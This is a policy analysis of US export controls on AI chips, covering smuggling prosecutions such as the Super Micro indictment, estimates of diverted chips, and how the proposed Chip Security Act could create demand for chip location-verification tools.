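# Export-control enforcement as a domestic source of demand for chip verification technology

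## Export controls on AI chips and the demand for ways to check them

The United States restricts the export of AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Since October 2022, exporting the most capable ones to China has required a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these rules. Smugglers have still got many chips into China, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025. BIS therefore has reason to want to know where chips are after they are sold. People who hope that governments will one day agree to limit AI development also want a way to locate chips, because each government would want to check that the others were complying. Some researchers think that efforts to catch smugglers could fund tools that such an agreement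 would later need.

### What the controls cover

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military applications. Under the Act, BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the buyer and the intended use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the Act also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a single country, whether by foreigners or Americans. Reselling a server can therefore be illegal even if it was legally exported from the United States years earlier.

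The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the regulations, decides licence applications together with other agencies, and investigates breaches. According to its *Enforcement leadership* page, its enforcement arm has criminal investigators, analysts and compliance specialists who work alongside the licensing officers. BIS handles civil penalties, and the Justice Department prosecutes people who knowingly break the rules. Policy sometimes comes from outside BIS. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials credit the text of the newest rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

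The first rule in the series, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022), controlled exports of advanced computing chips and computers that contain them. It covered Nvidia's two flagship AI chips of the time, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market whose links to neighbouring chips were slower than the rule's threshold of 600 gigabytes a second. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, reacted by promising to control any chip redesigned to get around a threshold "the very next day". BIS took about a year. In October 2023 it replaced the link-speed threshold with limits based on a chip's total processing performance and performance density, which caught both models, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. BIS required a licence for the H20 as well in the spring of 2025,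 then approved sales that summer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since loosened the rules and then tightened them again. Until January 2026 it reviewed applications to send chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers describe as an effective bar. It now decides case by case for chips up to roughly that level, under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026). Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025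 plan for worldwide licensing that BIS never enforced. (Because of an executive order, official texts now use "SI", for Super Intelligence, instead of "AI".)

### From the designer to the user

Diversion means moving a lawfully exported chip to a place or user that its authorisation does not cover. The way companies sell AI chips creates many opportunities for diversion. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the routes for Nvidia's products. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which install the chips in complete machines. Others buy through distribution, where a few large distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics) rarely deal with end customers and mostly supply resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world. On the longest route,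 a chip passes from designer to server builder to distributor to reseller before it reaches the end user.

Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, told Tavenner that each of these transactions creates an opportunity for smuggling. He also said that factories outside the United States make most of the AI chips American firms sell abroad, which makes it harder for US law enforcement to notice a diversion or step in.

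Legal responsibility also weakens along the same chain. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. BIS interprets that word fairly broadly. A seller who sees warning signs in a deal must ask questions, and may not "self-blind" by avoiding the answers. Still, a firm three sales away from the user normally learns very little, and its liability depends mostly on what it learns. Foreign resellers are liable too, but Avellar and Grunewald concede that tracing a chip through a foreign company's books may be impractical unless that company's government cooperates.

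*Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a survey by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers three recent prosecutions that show where export controls can be evaded. In the case the Justice Department calls Operation Gatekeeper, the accused allegedly used straw buyers to pass chips off as purchases for customers in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand. They then allegedly had workers in American warehouses relabel the chips with an invented brand and declare them as "adapters". Prosecutors put the exports and attempted exports at $160 million or more. In the second case, a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which had no legitimate role in the chip industry, allegedly ordered chips and produced fake contracts for users in Malaysia and Thailand. The third concerns ALX Solutions, a Californian firm founded 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips it allegedly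 shipped through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The firm also failed a BIS check in Singapore.

Three of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 appear in these cases. Investigators needed no new technology to find the warning signs in the ALX complaint: misclassified goods, customers with no equipment to run the chips, and payments from companies that were not receiving anything. Any benefit from chip verification would be in addition to this kind of work. Such work has not ended the smuggling. New Kerala reported that David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, told lawmakers in 2026, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on."

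### Where a chip is, who uses it and what for

Chip verification is any method of establishing facts about a chip after its sale. Avellar and Grunewald sort these methods by what an inspector wants to find out.

Location matters when a chip licensed for Malaysia turns up in Shenzhen. An inspector can visit, the owner can produce records, or the chip can send a signal. The user's identity matters when the chip is where it should be but the company that bought it is a front. Finding this out requires checking ownership records, sanctions lists and the names of directors. Much of this happens before the sale, as know-your-customer checks, which Avellar and Grunewald also count as verification. Use matters because a legitimate company in a permitted country may still run something on its chips that the rules forbid, or rent out more computing power than they allow.

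Until recently the controls depended mostly on where the chips were. When Avellar and Grunewald wrote in the summer of 2026, BIS did not directly regulate cloud access, so a Chinese company could rent time on chips in a third country without any chip crossing a border. The November rule closed part of that gap by requiring an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS's ceiling for the H200 class is 21,000 units a chip, so the threshold is more than 570 such chips.

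A location check on those 570 chips would find nothing wrong. To apply the rule, BIS needs to know who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, so whether a data centre needs a licence can depend on what its Chinese customer runs. That is much harder to establish than where the chips are.

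However, six of the ten available methods that Avellar and Grunewald list concern location, including the only three they rate as highly effective: on-site inspection, surprise requests to send in a particular chip for examination, and timing a chip's replies to a server at a known place. They propose two methods for checking use. An auditor can compare a customer's declared purpose with its line of business, though a well-chosen front company would pass. Or an auditor can estimate how much computation a cloud provider sold to each customer by multiplying the peak speed of a chip by the number of chips, the time they ran and the share of their capacity in use. This estimate doesn't show what the customer computed. Avellar and Grunewald based all their ratings on judgement, without empirical testing.

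Any method that relies on a signal must also establish which chip is responding, which is done through attestation. The chip holds a secret cryptographic key, a server sends it a new message, and the chip returns a reply that only the holder of that key could have produced. A valid reply identifies the chip far more reliably than a serial number on a sticker, but it doesn't by itself show where the chip is or who owns it.

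### Who would buy the tools

If states agreed to limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, they would need ways to check compliance across borders, and those take time and money to develop. Nobody is obliged to buy these tools until an agreement exists, but negotiators may see little point in an agreement that nobody can verify. Export enforcement seems to offer a way around this problem because it gives one government a reason to want some of the tools now. Avellar and Grunewald make a modest version of this argument, which is that export controls are an opportunity to test mechanisms that a later agreement could use, with some immediate benefit to enforcement.

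Export-control enforcement helps treaty verification only if it brings in money or labour that would not have come anyway, and if the resulting tools are somewhat useful to states that distrust each other. Either condition can fail while the other holds. Congress could compel chip companies to spend heavily on a system that only BIS would trust, or a foundation could pay for an excellent treaty tool without any pressure from export enforcement.

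Demand for verification can take at least four forms. The firmest is a legal duty, like the one Congress is considering in the Chip Security Act. A legal duty makes companies pay for verification whether or not they value the result, and it lasts until someone repeals it. BIS can create narrower duties by attaching conditions to licences.

Government purchasing is a more direct source of demand. US authorities have hidden location trackers in chip shipments they thought were likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). As Morrison Foerster note, Congress also raised BIS's budget for fiscal year 2026 by 23 per cent, with several million dollars specifically for semiconductor enforcement. But BIS could spend the whole increase on agents and analysts, so it creates demand for verification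 tools only to the extent that BIS buys them.

When companies develop tools before the law requires them, their motives are harder to interpret. A company may build a tool to prepare for a law or to persuade legislators that they don't need to pass one, and it can drop the work once a law looks less likely. Research grants can pay for prototypes long before there is a market. They are probably the weakest evidence that export-control enforcement creates domestic demand, because a grant-maker may have had an international agreement in mind from the start.

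Four questions help to separate demand that enforcement created from things that merely resemble it:

1. Did anyone commit money or labour? A recommendation in a policy paper commits nobody, and neither does a bill that has not passed.
2. Would they have done so without enforcement pressure? Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* attributes the interest in these methods to counterfeiting as well as to export controls, and data-centre operators have their own reasons to keep track of expensive equipment. Only what enforcement added counts in favour of the argument.
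3. What does the tool verify? A limit on training would turn largely on use, and a tool that establishes only where a chip is would answer a small part of that.
4. Who would have to trust it? For export enforcement BIS is the audience that counts, and even there the choice of operator is delicate. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a study of location verification by Feldgoise and two colleagues, recommends that a third party with BIS certification run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Under an agreement with China, officials in Beijing would have to believe the readings too, and BIS's certificate would hardly reassure them.

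## The Super Micro indictment and the limits of inspection

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men connected with the server builder Super Micro Computer. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw helped found the company in 1993 and sat on its board until that day. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer". The indictment charges all three with conspiring to break export-control law, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government. The first charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

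The U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the indictment, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the customer elsewhere in the region. The customer then had a logistics firm repackage the servers and send them to China. False paperwork naming the customer as the end user got the orders through Super Micro's approval process. Prosecutors also allege that, after the real servers had gone to China, the defendants had thousands of dummy servers set out for inspection, first by Super Micro's auditors and later by the Commerce Department.

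According to the March release, the Southeast Asian company spent $2.5 billion on Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports usually give that figure as the size of the smuggling scheme, but it is not the value of the servers that reached China. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, and they give no figure for the rest of the period. They describe the diversion as massive, so the total is presumably well above $510 million.

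### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, lists four counts, the three from March plus conspiracy to obstruct justice. A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved the trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which could turn up documents that help the defence.

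On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the original. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the new indictment adds a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleges that the conspirators acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, and its customers. International Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'* (2026) describes Shao as a Chinese businessman accused of helping to finance the purchases. Faisal's *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (2026) reported the same day that Chang and Shao are both fugitives.

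Only Sun has admitted guilt, and no jury has heard the evidence against anyone else. The plea makes it hard to doubt that some diversion took place, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew or did, or how much of the $2.5 billion went to China. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia, and Super Micro's chief executive has called the company a victim.

### What inspectors could have found

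Super Micro had a compliance team and sent auditors to the customer's warehouse in August 2025. It had also conducted an earlier review in 2024, after its accounting firm resigned in the middle of an audit. That review, led by a board member, covered 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to get around the controls. Gerut (2026) notes in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the alleged scheme was running at the time.

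The weakness of site visits had also been reported 15 months before the indictment. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee in 2025 cited press reports from December 2024 that smugglers who received notice of an inspection were preparing fakes.

Avellar and Grunewald, who rate on-site inspection as one of the most effective methods available, use the Super Micro case to explain how to improve it. Inspectors should check the credentials of whoever meets them against names submitted in advance, and should test whether the machines work. They also need to know what should be on site, which is harder to arrange. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, which show how much a customer has received over the years but not what it has on site today. Only operators of data centres that BIS has approved in advance (Validated End Users) must keep an inventory log for BIS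 and report twice a year. Without a current list, an inspector can confirm that a room is full of servers but can't easily tell whether some are missing.

Even a perfect inspection would have come too late to stop some of the shipments. According to prosecutors, half a billion dollars' worth of servers had left for China by mid-May 2025. Super Micro's auditors arrived about three months later, and the Commerce Department conducted its inspection in December. Catching the fraud in August might still have stopped later shipments.

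The case is weaker evidence against inspection than it looks. Prosecutors describe an attempt to pass the Commerce Department's inspection but don't say whether it succeeded. About three months later, they had an indictment and surveillance footage from the warehouse. Officials may have been suspicious before they arrived, in which case the visit added evidence to an investigation that was already making progress.

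It's also not obvious that a signal from the chip would have worked better in this case. Avellar and Grunewald caution that timing a chip's replies reveals little before the chip is installed, while it is in transit or in a warehouse. The customer was supposedly keeping its servers in storage. Anyone who tried to contact them would probably have got no reply, but servers that really were in storage wouldn't have replied either. Many months without a reply from so many machines would have been a good reason to visit, but arguably so was the customer's buying billions of dollars' worth of scarce hardware and leaving it in storage.

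Super Micro responded by hiring a law firm and a forensic accounting firm for a second internal investigation, which in August 2026 reported no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme. The company dismissed some staff and promised better policies and procedures, though Gerut notes that it gave few details. The indictment clearly cost the company money, but none of the measures it announced involved spending on chip verification.

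### Counting chips that nobody caught

The Super Micro case is the largest of a growing number. The day before the House committee discussed below voted on its bill, the Justice Department charged three people with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips for China through Thailand, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026). In the autumn, prosecutors accused a Californian of sending $300 million of AI servers to China, as Constantin reported. Taiwan has also opened cases. In August, prosecutors there indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, for allegedly helping to forge documents, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica.

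Feldgoise told Tavenner that indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten schemes. Adding them up gives a minimum, because any figure for the total has to include undiscovered schemes, which researchers can only model.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published one such model by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (CNAS 2025). *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has a newer one. Epoch counts in "H100-equivalents", so a chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. The table compares both models with the figure that Tavenner quotes without giving its source.

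| Source | Period | Unit | Range | Central or single figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | about 140,000 |
| Tavenner | 2024 and 2025 | chips | none given | over 450,000 |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 660,000 |

The last two figures may be closer than they look, because many of the chips smuggled in 2025 were probably newer and faster than the H100. Subtracting the first row from the second may not give a reliable figure for 2025, because the two may rest on different assumptions.

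In a probabilistic model of this kind, researchers assign a range of values to each thing they are unsure of, such as how many chips a reported scheme moved, how reliable the report is, and what share of all smuggling is ever detected. A computer draws a value from every range, works out the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the totals is the estimate. Epoch's range contains 90 per cent of the probability.

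Most of the uncertainty in the estimates comes from not knowing what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch finds evidence in indictments and investigative reporting for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. If half of all smuggling stays hidden, the total is about 600,000, which is close to Epoch's median. If 90 per cent stays hidden, the total is 3 million, nearly twice the top of Epoch's range. Feldgoise uses the same two percentages to explain why the estimates are so uncertain. Studying the known cases more closely doesn't help much, because they don't show how many others there were. They may also be unrepresentative. Investigators could be catching mostly the largest schemes or mostly the careless ones, and the amount of hidden smuggling would be different in each case. Because the detection rate is unknown, the run of indictments in 2026 could reflect either more smuggling or better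 policing.

Trade statistics can point to possible smuggling even when no one is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap covers only one route, and it is only suggestive, because countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port or two customs services classifying them differently.

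If a server with eight chips costs about $400,000, then by a rough conversion the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would have bought about 50,000 chips, a ninth of the 450,000 that Tavenner mentions. One customer of one server builder could then account for a noticeable share of the problem, which would suggest that a few large cases matter more than many small ones.

The importance of smuggling to China's AI industry is about as uncertain as the number of chips smuggled. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1 and 40 per cent of the computing power China acquired for training in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled computing power to the end of 2025 equals about a third of China's total AI computing power. An expensive verification system would be hard to justify at the low end of these ranges but well worth its cost at the high end.

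Chip verification could reduce this uncertainty as well as catch smugglers, though the first benefit gets less attention. If BIS checked on 1,000 randomly chosen exported chips and their owners could not account for 100, it could estimate that about 10 per cent of all exported chips were missing, give or take two percentage points. Some of those would be broken or scrapped rather than smuggled, but BIS would still have a measured rate of missing chips instead of an assumed one.

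### Too few inspectors

BIS relies on end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be and whether the buyer is using them as declared. It carries out about 1,500 a year worldwide, covering every kind of controlled item, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Export control officers posted abroad do much of this work. BIS has one officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region through which the alleged Super Micro route ran. The region also includes four of the five countries BIS singled out in November.

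Avellar and Grunewald attribute BIS's difficulties largely to a small budget and outdated technology. Checking a serial number is useful only if someone can quickly compare it with the licence, the export filing and the warehouse receipt. They propose an online platform where companies would upload these documents and language models would do much of the first review. This software would involve nothing inside the chip, but it might well help more than a better sensor.

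The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. Congress would have to appropriate the money, and it showed some willingness to do so when it raised BIS's budget by 23 per cent for fiscal 2026. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full amount would leave BIS short of funds.

Because of this shortage, smuggling creates demand for verification technology. To inspect twice as many sites, BIS needs about twice as many inspectors, each with travel, language skills and the host government's cooperation. A server that sends timed messages to chips can contact 100,000 of them for little more than it costs to contact 1,000. Avellar and Grunewald cite BIS's limited resources as a reason to favour methods that use existing technology, that private companies can carry out, and that don't require many more government staff.

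If a shortage of enforcement resources creates the demand for chip verification, a larger BIS budget could weaken that demand. With ten officers in Southeast Asia, BIS would have less need for chips that report their own location. But it would also have money to buy verification tools and hire people to investigate the alerts, which are of little use without follow-up. The net effect on demand probably depends on how BIS divides the money.

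### Trackers and informants

Some enforcement methods don't rely on the chip itself. For example, US authorities have hidden trackers in suspect shipments. A tracker follows a particular shipment without any action by Nvidia or the buyer. If it turns up in China, prosecutors have evidence that a jury can easily understand.

Trackers work only when somebody already suspects a shipment and can get physical access to it, so they suit a few dozen investigations but not a few hundred thousand chips. If the prosecutors' account is right, the Super Micro orders came with documents that had satisfied the company's own compliance team, and the first legs were ordinary deliveries between the company's own sites and to its customer. An official choosing which shipments to track would therefore have needed information that wasn't in the paperwork.

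The alleged conspiracy involved executives at the Southeast Asian company, several brokers, a logistics firm and buyers in China, and any of them could have reported it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would reward such people for reporting export-control violations. Rewards cost the government little, since it pays only for tips that produce results. An insider can also identify the real customer behind a front company, which a location check cannot do. Rewards are less useful where everyone involved is making good money and lives beyond the reach of American law, or fears what might happen to an informant in China.

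Trackers and informants might reduce the demand for verification tools among legislators, since one who dislikes putting new duties on chip companies can support rewards for informants and still claim to have acted on smuggling. At BIS, the methods seem more likely to reinforce each other. Officers have to confirm tips, and a quick check on whether a named company's chips still respond from Malaysia would help them decide which of several tips justifies a trip. If a group of chips has stopped responding, that is a reason to put a tracker in the same customer's next shipment.

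Companies face conflicting incentives. Rewards make diversions more likely to be discovered, which gives a server builder a reason to find them first. But sellers are liable largely for what they know, and a tool that reports the location of every chip gives them a great deal of knowledge. A company that bought the tool and was slow to act on an alarm could be worse off than one that never had it. The rule against deliberately avoiding information limits the advantage of not having the tool, but it is far from clear that the rule requires anyone to install new technology. Voluntary demand may therefore stay weak even among companies that want to stop smuggling, which would make a legal duty more important.

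### From indictment to committee vote

On 26 March 2026, a week after the indictment became public, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on the location of exported chips. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the effort had "gained new urgency" from the case.

The Super Micro indictment probably played some part in the bill's progress. A co-founder of the well-known American company had just appeared in court in a case involving billions of dollars' worth of servers, and photographs in the case illustrated the problem the bill addressed. Members of both parties supported the bill.

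The indictment can't have produced the bill, whose sponsors had introduced it ten months earlier, in May 2025. At most, the indictment affected when the committee voted and how easily the bill passed. The vote may already have been planned, since it came only a week after the indictment and committees normally choose their agendas some days in advance. Worry about smuggling, which had been growing since at least 2024, could also have led prosecutors to bring cases and legislators to advance bills independently of each other.

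Better evidence would be the date the committee's leaders put the bill on the agenda, changes to the text after 19 March, or members who cited the case when they dropped their opposition to the bill. Such shifts are hard to trace because the committee decided by voice vote, which doesn't record how each member voted.

Even if the indictment hurried the committee along, it was an argument for stricter enforcement in general, and legislators could draw different conclusions from it. Two months later the Senate passed the bill to reward informants, which requires no new technology.

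## The Chip Security Act: a proposed duty to verify where chips are

The Chip Security Act would oblige the Commerce Department to require some form of verification for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It had not become law by 7 December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. If the Chip Security Act passes, companies will have to pay for some kind of check, but not necessarily for new technology. The sponsors have rewritten the bill several times, and recent versions would allow Commerce to accept an in-person count of the servers in a data centre.

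### Nineteen months in Congress

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House version with sponsors from both parties. Commerce would have had 180 days after enactment to require location verification on exported AI chips.

Two months later the White House endorsed the general idea. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, recommended that Commerce and other offices work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute". This helped the sponsors, who could now cite the president's own plan. But the recommendation did not commit anyone to buying the technology, and the plan set no deadline.

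In August 2025, Huizenga drafted a version of the Chip Security Act as an amendment to that year's defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). The draft was unfinished and still contained a drafter's query about what record a company would have to keep. The measure did not become law that year.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text in March 2026. Accounts differ on whether it did so by voice vote or by a recorded vote of 42 to 0, but either way there seems to have been little resistance.

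The sponsors also wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asking the department to require location verification under its existing powers. BIS could impose part of what the bill demands through licence conditions, but it has not made location verification a general condition of exporting AI chips. This supports the case for a law, but it also raises doubts about how vigorously Commerce would use the discretion that the law would leave it.

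At the end of June, Huizenga offered a new version of the Chip Security Act as an amendment to the 2027 defence bill, the NDAA (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). By mid-July, there was a move to add it to the NDAA together with two other export-control measures, the AI OVERWATCH Act, on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking machines (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, and the two chambers had to agree on a single text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

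Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and had been an important holdout, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that nobody else's approval was needed and that the final text could appear within days. Four days later, Scott was still predicting that the measures could pass in December, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026). Senator Jim Banks was still urging colleagues to vote for them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists the House's own texts but no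 compromise text.

The wording that would become law is therefore unsettled, and the June amendment is only the best available guide to it. Faisal describes the agreed measure as a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that negotiators kept the choice between technology and stocktaking.

A scandal as well as smuggling moved the bill in December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) connects the renewed interest to the controversy over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, the cloud company in the new Super Micro indictment. Scott announced support on the day Huang testified to the Banking Committee. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Huang as saying at that hearing, "Regretfully,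 I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." It's hard to separate the effects of the smuggling and the scandal on support for the bill, since the two involve some of the same companies. Some of the momentum may fade as news coverage declines, but if Congress had already enacted the duty by then, it would remain.

### What Commerce would have to require

The June amendment covers AI chips, and computers containing them, that fall under the main export-control categories for advanced computing. It also covers "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" items, so a different classification number alone would not exempt a new product. Commerce must keep adjusting the definition so that it includes only products designed or marketed for data centres. The definition excludes gaming cards, ordinary central processors and most network switches.

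The duty applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but not to chips in the United States. That leaves a gap for schemes like the one alleged in Operation Gatekeeper, which relied partly on sales to supposed American customers. A smuggler who hides an export will not arrange an audit for it, so audits abroad would not cover chips that leave through a false domestic sale. A mechanism in the chip's firmware might still help, because a designer would probably find it simpler to install the same firmware on every chip than to maintain a separate version for export.

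The central requirement has changed more than the bill's name would suggest:

| Version | Deadline after enactment | What the check must establish |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | 180 days | where the chip is |
| August 2025 draft | one year | where the chip is |
| March 2026 committee text | one year | whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable" |
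| June 2026 amendment | one year | the same, to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |

A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other that Commerce adds. Under the 2026 versions, a mechanism can therefore be good enough if it reliably rules out these countries, even if it can't show which building or country a chip is in. That is an easier technical problem, and it fits the main worry about smuggling. But it would leave Commerce with less information about a chip that had moved from its licensed owner in Malaysia to an unknown one in Thailand, and that chip might later be sent on to a destination of concern.

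The provision in the last row of the table gives Commerce much control over its own obligation. Within 210 days of enactment, the department must report to Congress on possible mechanisms, their costs and the set it recommends. Its later rule has to require verification only to the extent consistent with those recommendations, so a cautious report would lead to a cautious rule. The March wording, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), does not tie the requirement to a report, although the word "practicable" also leaves room for argument.

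Both the August draft and the 2026 versions limit the first set of mechanisms to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. This protects companies from being ordered to install technology that doesn't exist, but a tool still in the laboratory on that date may not qualify. The clause therefore helps developers whose tools are ready by then more than those who come up with better ones later.

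If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, Commerce's report would be due in late July 2027, a proposed rule in late September and the final rule by the end of the year. Rehman complains that these periods are too long and assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), extended them. That may be right, but the longer period was already in the August 2025 draft, seven months before SIA publicly objected to the bill, so any lobbying that caused the change happened before that draft and in private.

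### Audits, signatures or signals

The bill calls an acceptable check a "chip security mechanism". The June amendment defines this to include physical measures, so the mechanism need not be built into the chip. Its examples include a periodic audit or inventory at the customer's approved site, a periodic "attestation" (a company's formal statement that all its chips are accounted for, not the cryptographic kind), and ping-based location verification, which uses timed messages from a landmark server. Commerce may also accept any other mechanism or combination of mechanisms that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

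The examples are alternatives, so a company could in principle comply without buying any new technology. The August 2025 draft already allowed this, since it listed audits and company certifications as well as pings.

The provision for company statements suits the large American cloud companies. A US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, can vouch for its chips if it verifiably certifies that it keeps continuous and secure control over them, including their operation, repair and disposal. One that owns a data centre in Malaysia and employs its staff could probably meet this test with its existing inventory software. A Malaysian firm that bought its servers through two resellers could not, unless Commerce declared it a reliable entity. Oddly, the detailed conditions about control refer only to American companies and their subsidiaries, so under a literal reading, a foreign company that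 Commerce considered reliable would face fewer written conditions than Microsoft or Amazon. Commerce could correct this in its rule.

The alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case cast more doubt on audits than on the other options. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, and that periodic audits would give a dishonest customer time to prepare. The objection is a good one, but besides meeting the definition, the mechanism must enable "reliable verification". Commerce could decide that an audit is reliable only if it comes without warning and the auditor switches the machines on, or it could decide that an annual count of serial numbers is enough.

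Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could accept signed statements from American cloud companies and audits in countries with good records, but require pings for little-known buyers in Southeast Asia. That would be a sensible use of limited resources, and it would create demand for new tools mainly where diversion is most likely. But the amendment also permits Commerce to let every exporter choose the cheapest option. Nor does it settle who must pay, because it leaves the proposed rule to clarify which "categories of persons" are subject to the duty. Companies that only manufacture chips are exempt, so the cost could fall on designers, server builders, exporters or customers.

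Letting companies choose how to verify location would not necessarily eliminate demand for verification technology. Suppose a server builder has sold 10,000 chips to one large data centre. An auditor can check them in one visit. If the builder had instead sold 20 chips to each of 500 customers, it would need 500 visits, and a signal from the chip would be more attractive. Companies with many small, scattered customers would therefore have a reason to buy tools even if Commerce accepted audits. However, large customers hold many of the chips, and for them older methods such as audits would often be cheaper.

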